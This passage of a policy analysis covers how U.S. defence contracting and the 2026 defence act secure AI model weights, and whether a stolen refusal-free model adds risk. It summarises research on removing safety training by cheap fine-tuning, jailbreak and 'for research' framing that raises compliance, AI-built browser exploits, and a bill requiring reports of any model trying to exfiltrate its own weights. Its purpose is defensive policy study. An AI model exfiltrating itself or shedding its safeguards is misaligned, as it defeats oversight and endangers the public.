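Contractors also have trouble telling which information is controlled. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) mentions complaints that officials mark it inconsistently. Model weights are probably harder for contracting officers to mark than drawings, because they can compare a new drawing with ones already marked, but few will have had to mark weights before.

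A contractor that loses one drawing in a thousand usually loses only a small part of the secret, but a thief who copies one weights file gets the whole model. The Level 2 list does not require the hardware cap on outgoing data or the two-person approval that the SL5 draft uses to prevent such theft.

The National Law Review lists ownership of fine-tuned weights among the open problems in defence contracting, and notes that the department's rules on rights in data and software were not designed for AI. It warns that a contractor may unintentionally give the government broad rights. Such rights could add to proliferation by letting an agency pass the weights to other contractors, each of which would hold another copy.

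### The case against heavier rules

In *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Department of War, 2026), the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, justified the suspension by saying that compliance costs were prohibitive, especially for small businesses, and that there were too few assessors to do the work by November. The head of the Small Business Administration said that more than 100,000 small firms were affected and that the cost was up to nearly $600,000, GovCon Wire reported. DefenseScoop reported that government research had suggested the rules would drive many companies out of defence work.

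Industry mostly supported the pause, as did over half of the more than 1,100 responses the department had received by September. Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, disagreed, arguing in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026) that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard. By late October the task force reviewing the scheme had outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix it, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

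The cost argument is strong for a machine shop that makes aircraft brackets but much weaker for companies that hold frontier weights, because there are few of them and most are very large. Even $600,000 is less than 1% of the cost of developing a leading model, which is hundreds of millions of dollars. But effective protection against foreign intelligence services costs far more than a CMMC certificate, and some holders are small. A startup that adapts an open-weight model for the army could not pay for shielded rooms and round-the-clock guards, and arguably shouldn't have to if the weights it started from are already public.

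Delay is a more serious objection for large suppliers. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes a January 2026 memorandum from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, that set an "AI Model Parity" requirement, which aims to have the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. A six-month security review would leave soldiers several versions behind, and staff who can't get an approved model may turn to an unapproved one. But a 30-day cycle also requires suppliers to regularly deliver new weights to every network and account for the old ones, while a company may go three years between self-assessments. Davies herself wants CMMC to rely less on checks made at a single point in time.

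Heavy rules would also shrink the pool of suppliers, which the department wants to widen. Fewer suppliers would probably mean fewer copies of the weights, and so less risk of theft. No rule can remove the conflict between widening the pool and preventing theft, but one could reduce it by letting many firms build software around a model while only a few hold the weights.

### AI security in the 2026 defence act

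The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the defence secretary to develop a cyber and physical security framework for AI that the department acquires, and then to write it into procurement rules. The covered technology includes "numerical parameters (including model weights)", source code and training data. The framework applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host such technology under an agreement with the department.

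That definition closes several of the gaps in CMMC. It applies whether or not the government paid for the weights, and however they are marked. It covers a cloud company even if the company only stores the file. The text can also be read to cover a developer's own copy of a model that the department has acquired, because the weights are a component of the system wherever they are stored. If the department reads it more narrowly, a spy could steal the same model from a less protected site.

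The framework must provide protection proportional to the national security risk of the technology "being stolen or tampered with", and it must cover insiders as well as outside attackers. Its strictest tier must give protection similar to that of national security systems, a category that includes classified military and intelligence networks. This would greatly improve security for weights in an ordinary commercial data centre but add much less for a copy on a secret network. The current rules for secret networks are only roughly the starting point of the draft SL5 standard.

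Section 1513 also directs the secretary to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment. Congress has therefore accepted part of the case against strict rules, and a future secretary could use this clause to justify weaker ones.

The section sets no deadline for the framework itself. It required only a status update to Congress within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) draws a discouraging comparison with CMMC, which began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defence act and was not finalised until the autumn of 2025. The new framework must also extend existing schemes, including CMMC, which another task force is now rewriting.

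*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) covers the department's own practice. It required a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days, and a report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on current practices, gaps and any new powers needed. The policy must address model tampering, data leakage, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) and "model extraction", which usually means reconstructing a model from its answers. The list does not name copying the weights file, but the broader instruction to secure models throughout their life ought to include it.

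All these dates have passed. *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, mentioned the June deadline for the status update soon after it passed. It is unclear whether the department met its deadlines. The update and the report go to congressional committees, so a lack of public information about them doesn't show that the department missed the deadlines. Contractors have to follow procurement rules, not reports to Congress.

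According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 6601 separately requires the director of the National Security Agency to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. The agency knows more than almost anyone about how states steal files, because it both carries out such theft and defends against it. But its guidance binds a contractor only if a contract includes it, and section 1513 would be the natural way to do that.

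According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), section 1533 also requires standards by June 2027 for assessing the AI models that the department develops or buys, and these standards must include security requirements.

In February, Kraus (2026) noted in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that the Pentagon was more tolerant of risk than Congress on most AI safety questions, but thought the two agreed on cybersecurity. The July suspension makes that agreement look weaker, although the department insists that only the paperwork has changed. The suspension is consistent with President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which, according to Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, promoted AI for cyber defence and rejected a licensing regime for AI development.

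### Senator Gillibrand's reporting bill

The rules so far aim to prevent theft. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would ensure that the government learns of any theft that occurs. She introduced it on 2 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. Kraus notes that most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has passed as part of the annual defence act, which makes the fiscal 2027 act an obvious place for the bill's provisions.

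The bill would require a reporting clause in the department's AI contracts, including existing ones. Contractors would have to report theft or unauthorised acquisition of model weights, credible evidence that someone had tried to steal them, and any attempt by a model to exfiltrate weights. They would have 72 hours from discovery to send a first report stating, as far as they knew, how the incident happened and whether anyone had accessed or removed weights. The department would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees of both chambers, so Congress should learn of a theft within about ten days of its discovery.

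Contractors must already report security incidents within 72 hours, but this rule is tied to systems that handle protected defence information. The bill explicitly covers model weights and would also require reports to Congress. It would create a record of attempted thefts, including failed ones, which would make the chance of theft easier to estimate. It would not help contractors discover thefts sooner, and the theft of the CIA's hacking tools went undiscovered for almost a year.

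Some of the drafting needs repair. The seven-day deadline runs from a report under subsection (b), which concerns guidance, but contractors report under subsection (c). A flaw that might let someone extract a model could fall under either the 72-hour rule or a separate seven-day rule for vulnerabilities.

The bigger weakness is the definition of who must report. The bill defines a covered contract as one for developing, hosting, integrating or providing a model, among other things, but a covered contractor as only an entity that "develops or provides a frontier artificial intelligence model to the Department". Because the first definition lists hosting and integration separately from provision and the second omits them, a court could conclude that a company that only hosts or integrates a model has no duty to report.

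Whether a company is covered would depend on how its deal is arranged. OpenAI, which contracts with the department directly, would be covered. A cloud company that sells the department access to another developer's model would arguably count as providing the model, and so would a software company that delivers a product with a model inside. A company that only runs the servers under its own hosting agreement probably would not. Unlike CMMC, the reporting section does not require contractors to pass the duty down to their subcontractors.

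This gap would do the most damage in the deployments described in the Anthropic litigation, where the developer could not see the running model and so would be unlikely to discover a theft. The cloud company's administrators might discover it, but the bill would not require them to report it. Adding "hosts or stores" to the definition would fix this, and section 1513 already uses similar words.

The duty also covers only frontier models that the defence secretary has designated as significant for national security. It applies only to the defence department, so it would not cover the o3 weights at Los Alamos, an Energy Department laboratory.

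### The European comparison

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The Act also applies to American developers that offer their models in Europe. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and it calls for companies to plan for insiders as well as outside attackers. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the code's cybersecurity measures as extensive.

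The Act does less to secure models held by governments, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that sells the same model to the public and to an army must still secure it as a commercial product, but a version made only for a defence ministry would probably be exempt. The duty to secure the model also rests on the provider, not on a ministry or contractor that later holds a copy.

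### No separate rule for loosened weights

None of the American measures requires stricter protection for helpful-only weights than for ordinary ones. CMMC classifies information by its origin and marking. Section 1513 gives priority to the "most highly capable" systems, and removing a model's refusals makes it comply with more requests without making it more capable. A framework that sorted models only by their scores on capability tests would put the helpful-only and ordinary versions of a model in the same tier.

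S. 4656 would require contractors to report unauthorised changes to a model's checkpoints (its saved weights) or safety filters, but not the removal of a model's refusals at the department's request. If someone then stole that model's weights, the contractor would have to identify the model but would not necessarily have to say that it no longer refused requests.

The defence department could create a stricter security tier without new legislation. Section 1513 ties protection to the risk from theft, so the framework could require contractors to measure how often each version of a model refuses harmful requests and to apply stricter security to versions that rarely refuse.

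## Whether a stolen helpful-only model is worse than a stolen ordinary one

A stricter security tier for models that rarely refuse makes sense only if a thief can do more harm with one of them than with an ordinary model. This is the fourth premise of the proliferation argument, and it faces a serious objection. A thief who steals either version leaves the external safeguards behind and writes the model's instructions, so the refusals learned in safety training are the only protection an ordinary copy has that a helpful-only copy lacks. Further training can remove those refusals. If removing them is easy and doesn't damage the model, a stolen ordinary copy soon becomes a helpful-only one, and the agency's choice between the two hardly matters.

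Most of the relevant evidence comes from open-weight models, because researchers can alter them freely. In this respect they resemble stolen models.

### The cost of removing refusals

The first studies, in 2023, found that removing safety training cost very little. One team removed it from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a successor to the leaked LLaMA models, for under $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The model's refusal rate fell to roughly 1%, as Hadley (2026) notes in *Guardrails Under Test*. Another team needed only about a hundred training examples to do the same.

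*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that fine-tuning a model on common, benign datasets can erode its guardrails. An agency that retrains an ordinary model on logistics reports may therefore slightly weaken the model's refusals without intending to.

The models of 2023 were weak by today's standards, so those results don't show whether a highly capable model stays capable once it stops refusing. OpenAI tested this on gpt-oss-120b before publishing the model's weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker with skilled engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its score on a test of graduate-level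 science.

The researchers then trained the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. On a test of written answers about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the retrained model beat the experts' score of about 20%. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In hacking, the released model had never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the extra training produced no clear improvement.

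The retrained biology model scored lower than o3, OpenAI's closed model of the time, on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and about the same on average on a set of outside tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged the retrained versions below its "High" risk threshold. Current models are much stronger, so that conclusion is out of date as a guide to the harm a frontier model could do.

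The comparison between the two kinds of weights is more likely to hold over time. A competent team at OpenAI turned ordinary weights into helpful-only weights without a noticeable loss of general ability. The team had one advantage that a thief would lack, which was access to the training system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. OpenAI also wanted to release the model, which gave it a reason to understate rather than exaggerate what retraining could do.

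Researchers have tried to build refusals that survive retraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews these attempts. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of training examples or more. When outsiders test them, even the best hold for only several hundred steps, each one a small adjustment to the weights. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

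Part of the problem is that each team picks its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) is an attempt to fix this, testing 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Simple attacks can also defeat defences built to stop more elaborate ones. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried two simple attacks on protected models and raised the success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Their improved defence cut the attacks' success by only 10% to 20%.

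*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) concludes that no known method definitively stops people from retraining open weights for harmful purposes. If someone found one, the fourth premise would become much stronger, because thieves could not train away an ordinary model's refusals, which a helpful-only model already lacks.

### Cheap removal and lost ability

OpenAI's retraining preserved the model's ability, but cheaper methods often reduce it. After the contractor EdgeRunner altered its military model to answer 69.5% of the veterans' questions, the model did only about 2% worse on other military tasks. When FitzGerald and colleagues raised the answer rate to 93%, it did 14% worse on military tasks and 5.6% worse on general ones.

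They also tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 12B that anyone can download. It answered 95.5% of the questions, but its average score on general tests was 12% lower than the original's, and its score on graduate-level science was 28% lower. The comparison is rough because OpenAI retrained a different model, but it suggests that an attacker with money and skilled engineers gets a better model than someone who uses a free tool.

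FitzGerald and colleagues recommend deeper training for military models, in which the developer would leave the relevant safety data out of post-training altogether. A thief who stole such a model would have a better one than they could get by quickly altering the ordinary version. They would have this advantage even if the model had learned nothing about the military, because it comes from the missing refusals.

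Large models are harder to alter, but Hadley reports that people have stripped large open-weight models of their guardrails within days of release. Researchers have also demonstrated targeted removal of guardrails on Kimi K2, a Chinese model with one trillion weights. When Hadley wrote in July 2026, it was not publicly known whether the newest models, such as the 2.8-trillion-weight Kimi K3, would resist such removal.

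A stolen closed model would probably be harder to retrain than an open one of the same size. Open-weight models come with documentation, and their users have tested the software that runs and retrains them. A thief who took only the weights of a closed model would have to write or adapt that software. Engineers at a state intelligence service could presumably do this, but a lone hobbyist might give up.

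### Requests that an ordinary model already answers

A helpful-only copy is more dangerous only for requests that the ordinary copy would refuse. Tech Against Terrorism tested how often models refuse by sending harmful requests to 27 of them and grading nearly 2,500 responses. The models refused outright 57% of the time. Another 15% of responses opened with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content. Two of the models had already had their safety training removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

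Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers said a request was for research rather than for causing harm. A thief could therefore get past some refusals without retraining the model.

This pilot covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. Hadley, who directs the project, uses the pilot to argue for more testing of this sort. But the testers tried each request only once and used no jailbreaks, so a persistent user would probably have got more help from the same models.

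Models also refuse requests on some subjects much more often than on others. They turned down about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of those about operational security, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. The original gpt-oss refused every question on OpenAI's biological threat test but none of the hacking tasks. According to Hadley, a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 found that its guardrails did not stop it from trying to develop exploits.

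A stolen helpful-only model seems to add the most risk in biology, chemistry and explosives, where ordinary models refuse the most requests. It seems to add less in hacking, at least when the ordinary version already helps with hacking tasks. An agency that wants helpful-only weights for its cyber unit may therefore create less extra risk than one that wants them for studying pathogens.

### Who would do the work

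According to Bengio and colleagues, many users of open-weight models have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, but motivated attackers have both. The skill required has fallen quickly. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose refusals someone had deliberately removed between January 2024 and early March 2026. Until November 2025, about 89 new models appeared each month. Then an automated tool replaced most of the expertise needed, and the rate rose to about 338 a month.

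Most of this activity involves small models, and those with 3 to 8 billion weights, which run on ordinary laptops, make up 41% of all entries. The numbers are therefore a better guide to how easily people can alter a small model than to how easily they could alter a stolen frontier model.

Few users do the work themselves. Other people had repackaged each original model an average of 2.4 times, mostly in compressed formats that suit home computers. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications that use such models and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The number of applications grew when the models became easier to install, not when more of them became available. One company, Venice.ai, commissioned a model that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests. It sells access to the model, so its customers don't need their own hardware.

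Criminals seem to prefer ready-made models too. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched the same platform by a different method and found 11,598 uncensored models. It cites reports that WormGPT, a service sold on underground forums, ran on one of the earliest uncensored models.

People without technical skills would gain a great deal from a ready-to-use helpful-only model, because they wouldn't make one themselves. But if someone leaked an ordinary frontier model to the public, hobbyists would try to remove its refusals and post the result. Unskilled users would have to wait for that version, perhaps only for days, and it might be somewhat damaged. After a private theft, nobody would post a modified version, so a criminal group would have to remove the refusals itself or hire someone to do it.

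### Dangerous knowledge left out of training

Removing refusals is quick partly because the model has already learned the information it refuses to give. A developer can try to prevent that learning by removing dangerous material from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this protection survives retraining.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) per model. One model learned from unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers first removed documents that might contain knowledge related to biological threats. The strictest filter looked for suspicious terms and discarded 8% to 9% of documents, many of them harmless. A more careful filter used a small AI classifier to check the suspicious documents and added less than 1% to the computing needed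 for training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about threat-related biology, where they were no better than chance in one format.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology over 10,000 steps, but the filtered models still resisted learning it. By this measure, filtering held up more than ten times better than protections added after pre-training, a result that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also highlights. Retraining on unrelated text quickly undid the other protections but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

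The experiment has several limits. Each retraining run took about 17 hours on two chips, and a state could do far more. The models were small, and the questions tested factual knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. The filtered models could also answer when the researchers gave them a passage containing the information. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried could withstand retraining combined with such a passage.

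OpenAI got a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. The company roughly halved several sets of biology data before training, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model trained on the full sets. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect. The two findings are compatible, since half of a large body of text may be enough to learn from. After reviewing both, Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering can work for a whole field of science but not for narrow topics or tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. They leave open whether it could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

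If a developer makes a helpful-only model and an ordinary one from the same filtered base model, both lack the knowledge that was filtered out. A thief faces the same obstacle with either, so filtering alone doesn't make the stolen helpful-only model worse.

The government version differs from the ordinary one if the developer restores the material it had removed. A biodefence laboratory might well ask for this, because a model that knows nothing about dangerous pathogens is of little use to it. A thief could not easily add the restored knowledge to an ordinary copy. But a government version with this knowledge and full safety training would be nearly as dangerous, because the thief could remove its refusals. Most of this danger therefore comes from the training that restores the knowledge.

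### Skills and secrets from military training

Other kinds of military training create the same problem. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) describes a model built for military tasks that runs offline and is competitive with OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. The paper's tests covered subjects such as combat medicine, logistics, cyber operations and aircraft. At the time, EdgeRunner was also experimenting with deeper training on a large collection of military text. Removing the refusals from a general-purpose model would not give it this military training.

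FitzGerald and colleagues say that developers must protect such models with state-of-the-art security, even those trained only on unclassified, public data. An enemy could collect the same documents, but stealing the model would save it the work of finding and checking them and training a model to apply them correctly. A militia would save more of this work than a rival state would, since the state already has its own manuals and specialists.

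A model trained on secret documents poses a different risk if stolen, because language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. Banerjee argues, without testing it, that a thief might be able to extract an AI company's trade secrets by prompting a model trained on its internal papers. How much a thief could recover would probably depend on how often each passage appeared in the training data, and a model can also invent convincing secrets. Still, an agency would be unwise to assume that a thief could recover nothing from a model trained on its intelligence reports.

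Safety training does little to protect secrets in a stolen model. It might teach the model not to recite classified passages, but the thief could remove that training, and the passages would still be in the weights. A helpful-only model built only for testing and trained without secret data would have no military secrets to reveal. An agency that worries mainly about secrets should therefore first check what data its contractor used to train the model.

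### Studying a model that is still in service

An enemy who steals a model that the military still uses can test attacks on the stolen copy. If analysts use the model to summarise thousands of intercepted reports, the enemy could feed forged reports to its copy, see which ones mislead it, and plant the best of them where the analysts will collect them. It could make as many attempts as it liked without the military seeing any of them. Bengio and colleagues note that open weights may help people find flaws in similar closed models, and an exact copy should be even more useful.

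This threat depends on how closely the stolen copy matches the model the agency is using. If the agency uses the same ordinary weights as the public, an enemy can already test the model through an account, although the developer may notice. An enemy normally can't access a version that exists only on classified networks, so stealing it reveals more. Once the agency switches to another model, the copy loses most of its value for this purpose.

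All this would be true of a military version that still refused requests, but the lack of refusals might make matters worse. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to resist prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model reads. Training a model to comply with everything could weaken that resistance, and an enemy with a copy could work out which hidden instructions the model obeys. This is conjecture, but if it's right, agencies should worry about the weaker resistance even when nobody has stolen the model.

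### Putting the difference into numbers

If a loosened file and an ordinary one are equally likely to escape, the extra risk of holding the loosened one is p × (L − O). If their chances of escaping differ, it is:

added risk = (p_L × L) − (p_O × O)

Here p_L and p_O are the yearly chances of losing the loosened file and the ordinary file, and L and O are still the harm each would do.

The value of O depends on who gets the ordinary copy. Let r be the chance that this person or group can remove the refusals or get a version from someone who has. Let k be the share of the harm that is still possible after any damage to the model's ability, and u the share that an unaltered ordinary copy could do anyway. Then:

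O = L × [r × k + (1 − r) × u]

The figures below are illustrative, not estimates. They assume the file has no military training, L is 100 for every holder, and u is 0.4.

| Who gets the copy | r | k | Harm from ordinary copy (O) | Yearly chance of loss | Added risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state intelligence service | 0.95 | 1.0 | 97 | 1% | 0.03 |
| A criminal group | 0.6 | 0.9 | 70 | 0.2% | 0.06 |
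| Someone who downloads a public leak | 0.2 | 0.8 | 48 | 0.2% | 0.10 |

The state service resembles the attacker that OpenAI simulated. It almost certainly removes the refusals without making the model less capable, so an ordinary copy does 97% as much harm as a helpful-only one. The added risk is 1% × 100 minus 1% × 97, or 0.03. The criminal group may fail to remove the refusals, or may settle for a cheap method that damages the model. The downloader usually has to use the model unmodified, so more than half the possible harm depends on whether the model already lacks refusals.

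The last row describes the period before anyone posts a loosened version of the leaked ordinary model. Once a good one is available, r might rise to 0.9. That would make O 76 and shrink the gap between the two files from 52 to 24, which is less than the criminal group's gap of 30. The time it takes for a good loosened version to appear matters a great deal, and for a very large closed model it could be longer than the few days it has taken for some open-weight models.

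Giving every holder the same L makes the gaps easy to compare, but a state could probably do much more harm than a criminal group. If the state's L were 1,000, the added risk from it would be 0.3, the largest of the three. The state would still do 97% as much harm with an ordinary copy, so an agency that switched from loosened to ordinary weights would remove only 3% of the risk from the state. To remove the rest, the agency would have to give up its copy or guard it better.

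The chances of loss may also differ. A spy might try harder to steal a file that is known to have no refusals. If that raised the state's chance of stealing it from 1% to 1.4%, with L back at 100, the added risk would rise from 0.03 to 0.43. If the agency guarded the loosened file better and cut the chance to 0.9%, the added risk would be −0.07, so the loosened file would be slightly safer to hold than the ordinary one. An agency could cancel the extra risk from the state by making the loosened file 3% less likely to be stolen, but it would need a 52% reduction to cancel the extra risk from a public leak.

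Military training can change the result much more than missing refusals do. Suppose memorised secrets and added skills raise the harm from the state's stolen copy to 150. The added risk over an ordinary file is then 1% × 150 minus 1% × 97, or 0.53. A military version that still refused would do about 97% of the 150 in the state's hands, or 145.5, so missing refusals would account for only about 0.05 of the added risk and military training for about 0.48.

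## How long a stolen copy stays useful and what else rivals can use

Stealing a model's weights adds little to a rival's power if the rival can download, copy or train a model almost as good, whether or not the stolen model refuses requests. These alternatives improve with time. A copy stolen today will run just as well in ten years, but by then much better models will probably be free to download.

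### How many months of advantage a theft buys

The time that open-weight developers take to catch up with closed models is a rough measure of how long a stolen model would keep its lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between each major open-weight model's release and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well on the same index. Several flagship models were roughly two to six months behind at release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when the gap had grown to 93 days.

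Other measures are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. CAISI (2026) gave a higher figure in April, placing the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

Test results conflict on whether the gap is wider or narrower for hacking than for general ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the hacking ability of closed models from six to seven months earlier, a wider gap than Epoch's average for general ability. CAISI (2026) found the reverse for the previous version, GLM-5.2, which was about six months behind overall but only four in hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight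 Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates a hacking gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

Suppose open-weight models match a closed model g months after its release, and a thief gets the weights a months after release. The thief gains g − a months of advantage, or none if a is larger than g. If the thief gets the weights before release, a is negative.

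| When the thief gets the weights | Two-month gap | Four-month gap | Six-and-a-half-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before release | 5 months | 7 months | 9.5 months |
| On the day of release | 2 months | 4 months | 6.5 months |
| Three months after release | None | 1 month | 3.5 months |
| A year after release | None | None | None |

If the defence department met its goal of using new models within 30 days of release, its copies would be up to a month old when they arrived. If open-weight models were four months behind, someone who stole a month-old copy as soon as it arrived would be three months ahead of them, minus the time needed to copy and install it. A slow theft could eliminate this lead. With an outbound limit of 500 kilobits per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about six months, and by then an open-weight model would usually have caught up.

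Open-weight models have already overtaken o3, the model whose weights are held at Los Alamos. On Epoch AI's index, o3 scores 147.3, and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released eight months after o3's weights reached the laboratory, scores 148.2. Several later open-weight models score higher. A thief might still want the laboratory's copy to study a model in service, or if the laboratory had trained it on its own data, but there is no public evidence of such training.

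Unreleased models are the main exception. Raschka notes that laboratories may reach a given score privately before any public model does, so the published gaps understate how far ahead their best models are. Banerjee sees real value in stealing such a model if it speeds up AI research, for example by making a laboratory's research five times faster. CAISI evaluates some models before release, and if it ever held their weights, its copies would be worth more to a thief than most copies agencies use for daily work.

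### Harm that outlasts the lead

A state that steals a model to get ahead of its rivals loses that benefit once they have better ones. But a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs only a model that can beat the hospital's defences, and newer models elsewhere don't make that model any weaker.

A model behind the frontier can still build working attacks. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model used the fixes to find the flaws, then built a web page that could read a file from any visitor's computer. It compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers had already spent more than $100,000 on preparation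 and preliminary tests, so a first-time attacker might pay much more than $1,000.

Better defences limited the harm. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Firefox's developers fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although the researchers also spent about $100,000 on computing for those.

Defenders can use a closed model's lead to prepare. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Someone who stole such a model early would have had the same ability to find flaws while most of them were still unpatched, so even a few months' lead can matter a great deal in hacking. In biology, a few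 months may be too short to prepare, since developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer than patching software.

Not all the later harm is due to the theft, however. For example, criminals using a stolen model might cause 10 units of harm a month for the 24 months defenders take to close the weaknesses they exploit, or 240 units in all. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after six months, the criminals could use that instead from then on, so the theft accounts for only the first 60 units. If open-weight developers permanently keep the dangerous knowledge out of their models, the theft accounts for all 240. If defenders need only three months, the theft accounts for 30 units in either case.

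Once an open-weight model without refusals has the same dangerous ability as a stolen model, it can replace either a helpful-only or an ordinary copy, so the helpful-only copy no longer adds extra harm. Open-weight models seem to take several months to catch up in hacking. They could take much longer in biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests.

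### Open-weight models that already comply

A rival who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals by further training, but may not need to do so to use it for hacking. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues met no refusals when they described their attacks as a security exercise. Z.ai had delayed the release of the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got it to comply by asking again.

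For hacking, then, a thief's main advantage over someone with an open-weight model is having a more capable model. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) compared Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous flagship, with the best closed models. When asked to write exploits for 41 flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome, the closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, the closed models reached step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. The testers had switched off the American closed models' external safeguards, which a thief would also be free of, so the comparison is fairly close to what a theft would have added in July 2026.

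Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is better evidence of a threat to small, poorly protected firms than to a bank.

### Distillation and the September advisory

Distillation lets a rival copy some of a closed model's abilities without its weights. In a September 2026 advisory, American agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai and called distillation "the core" of their development strategy, CyberScoop reported. The companies allegedly opened fraudulent accounts and sent requests through resellers that hid the requests' origin, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They also allegedly prompted models to describe the reasoning behind their answers, which developers normally hide. The agencies accuse Moonshot of taking millions of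 exchanges from Claude and GPT models, and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus.

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and the embassy had dismissed a similar White House memorandum in April as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions. The advisory describes distillation as a legitimate and useful research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The advisory also describes the Chinese state as "likely" aware of the campaigns, not as directing them.

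The advisory's details make large-scale distillation plausible, but they don't show how much of the six companies' progress came from it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled abilities may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting the practice. If he is right, the gap between closed and open-weight models would widen. Stolen weights would then stay ahead of open-weight models for longer, so curbing distillation would make theft more attractive.

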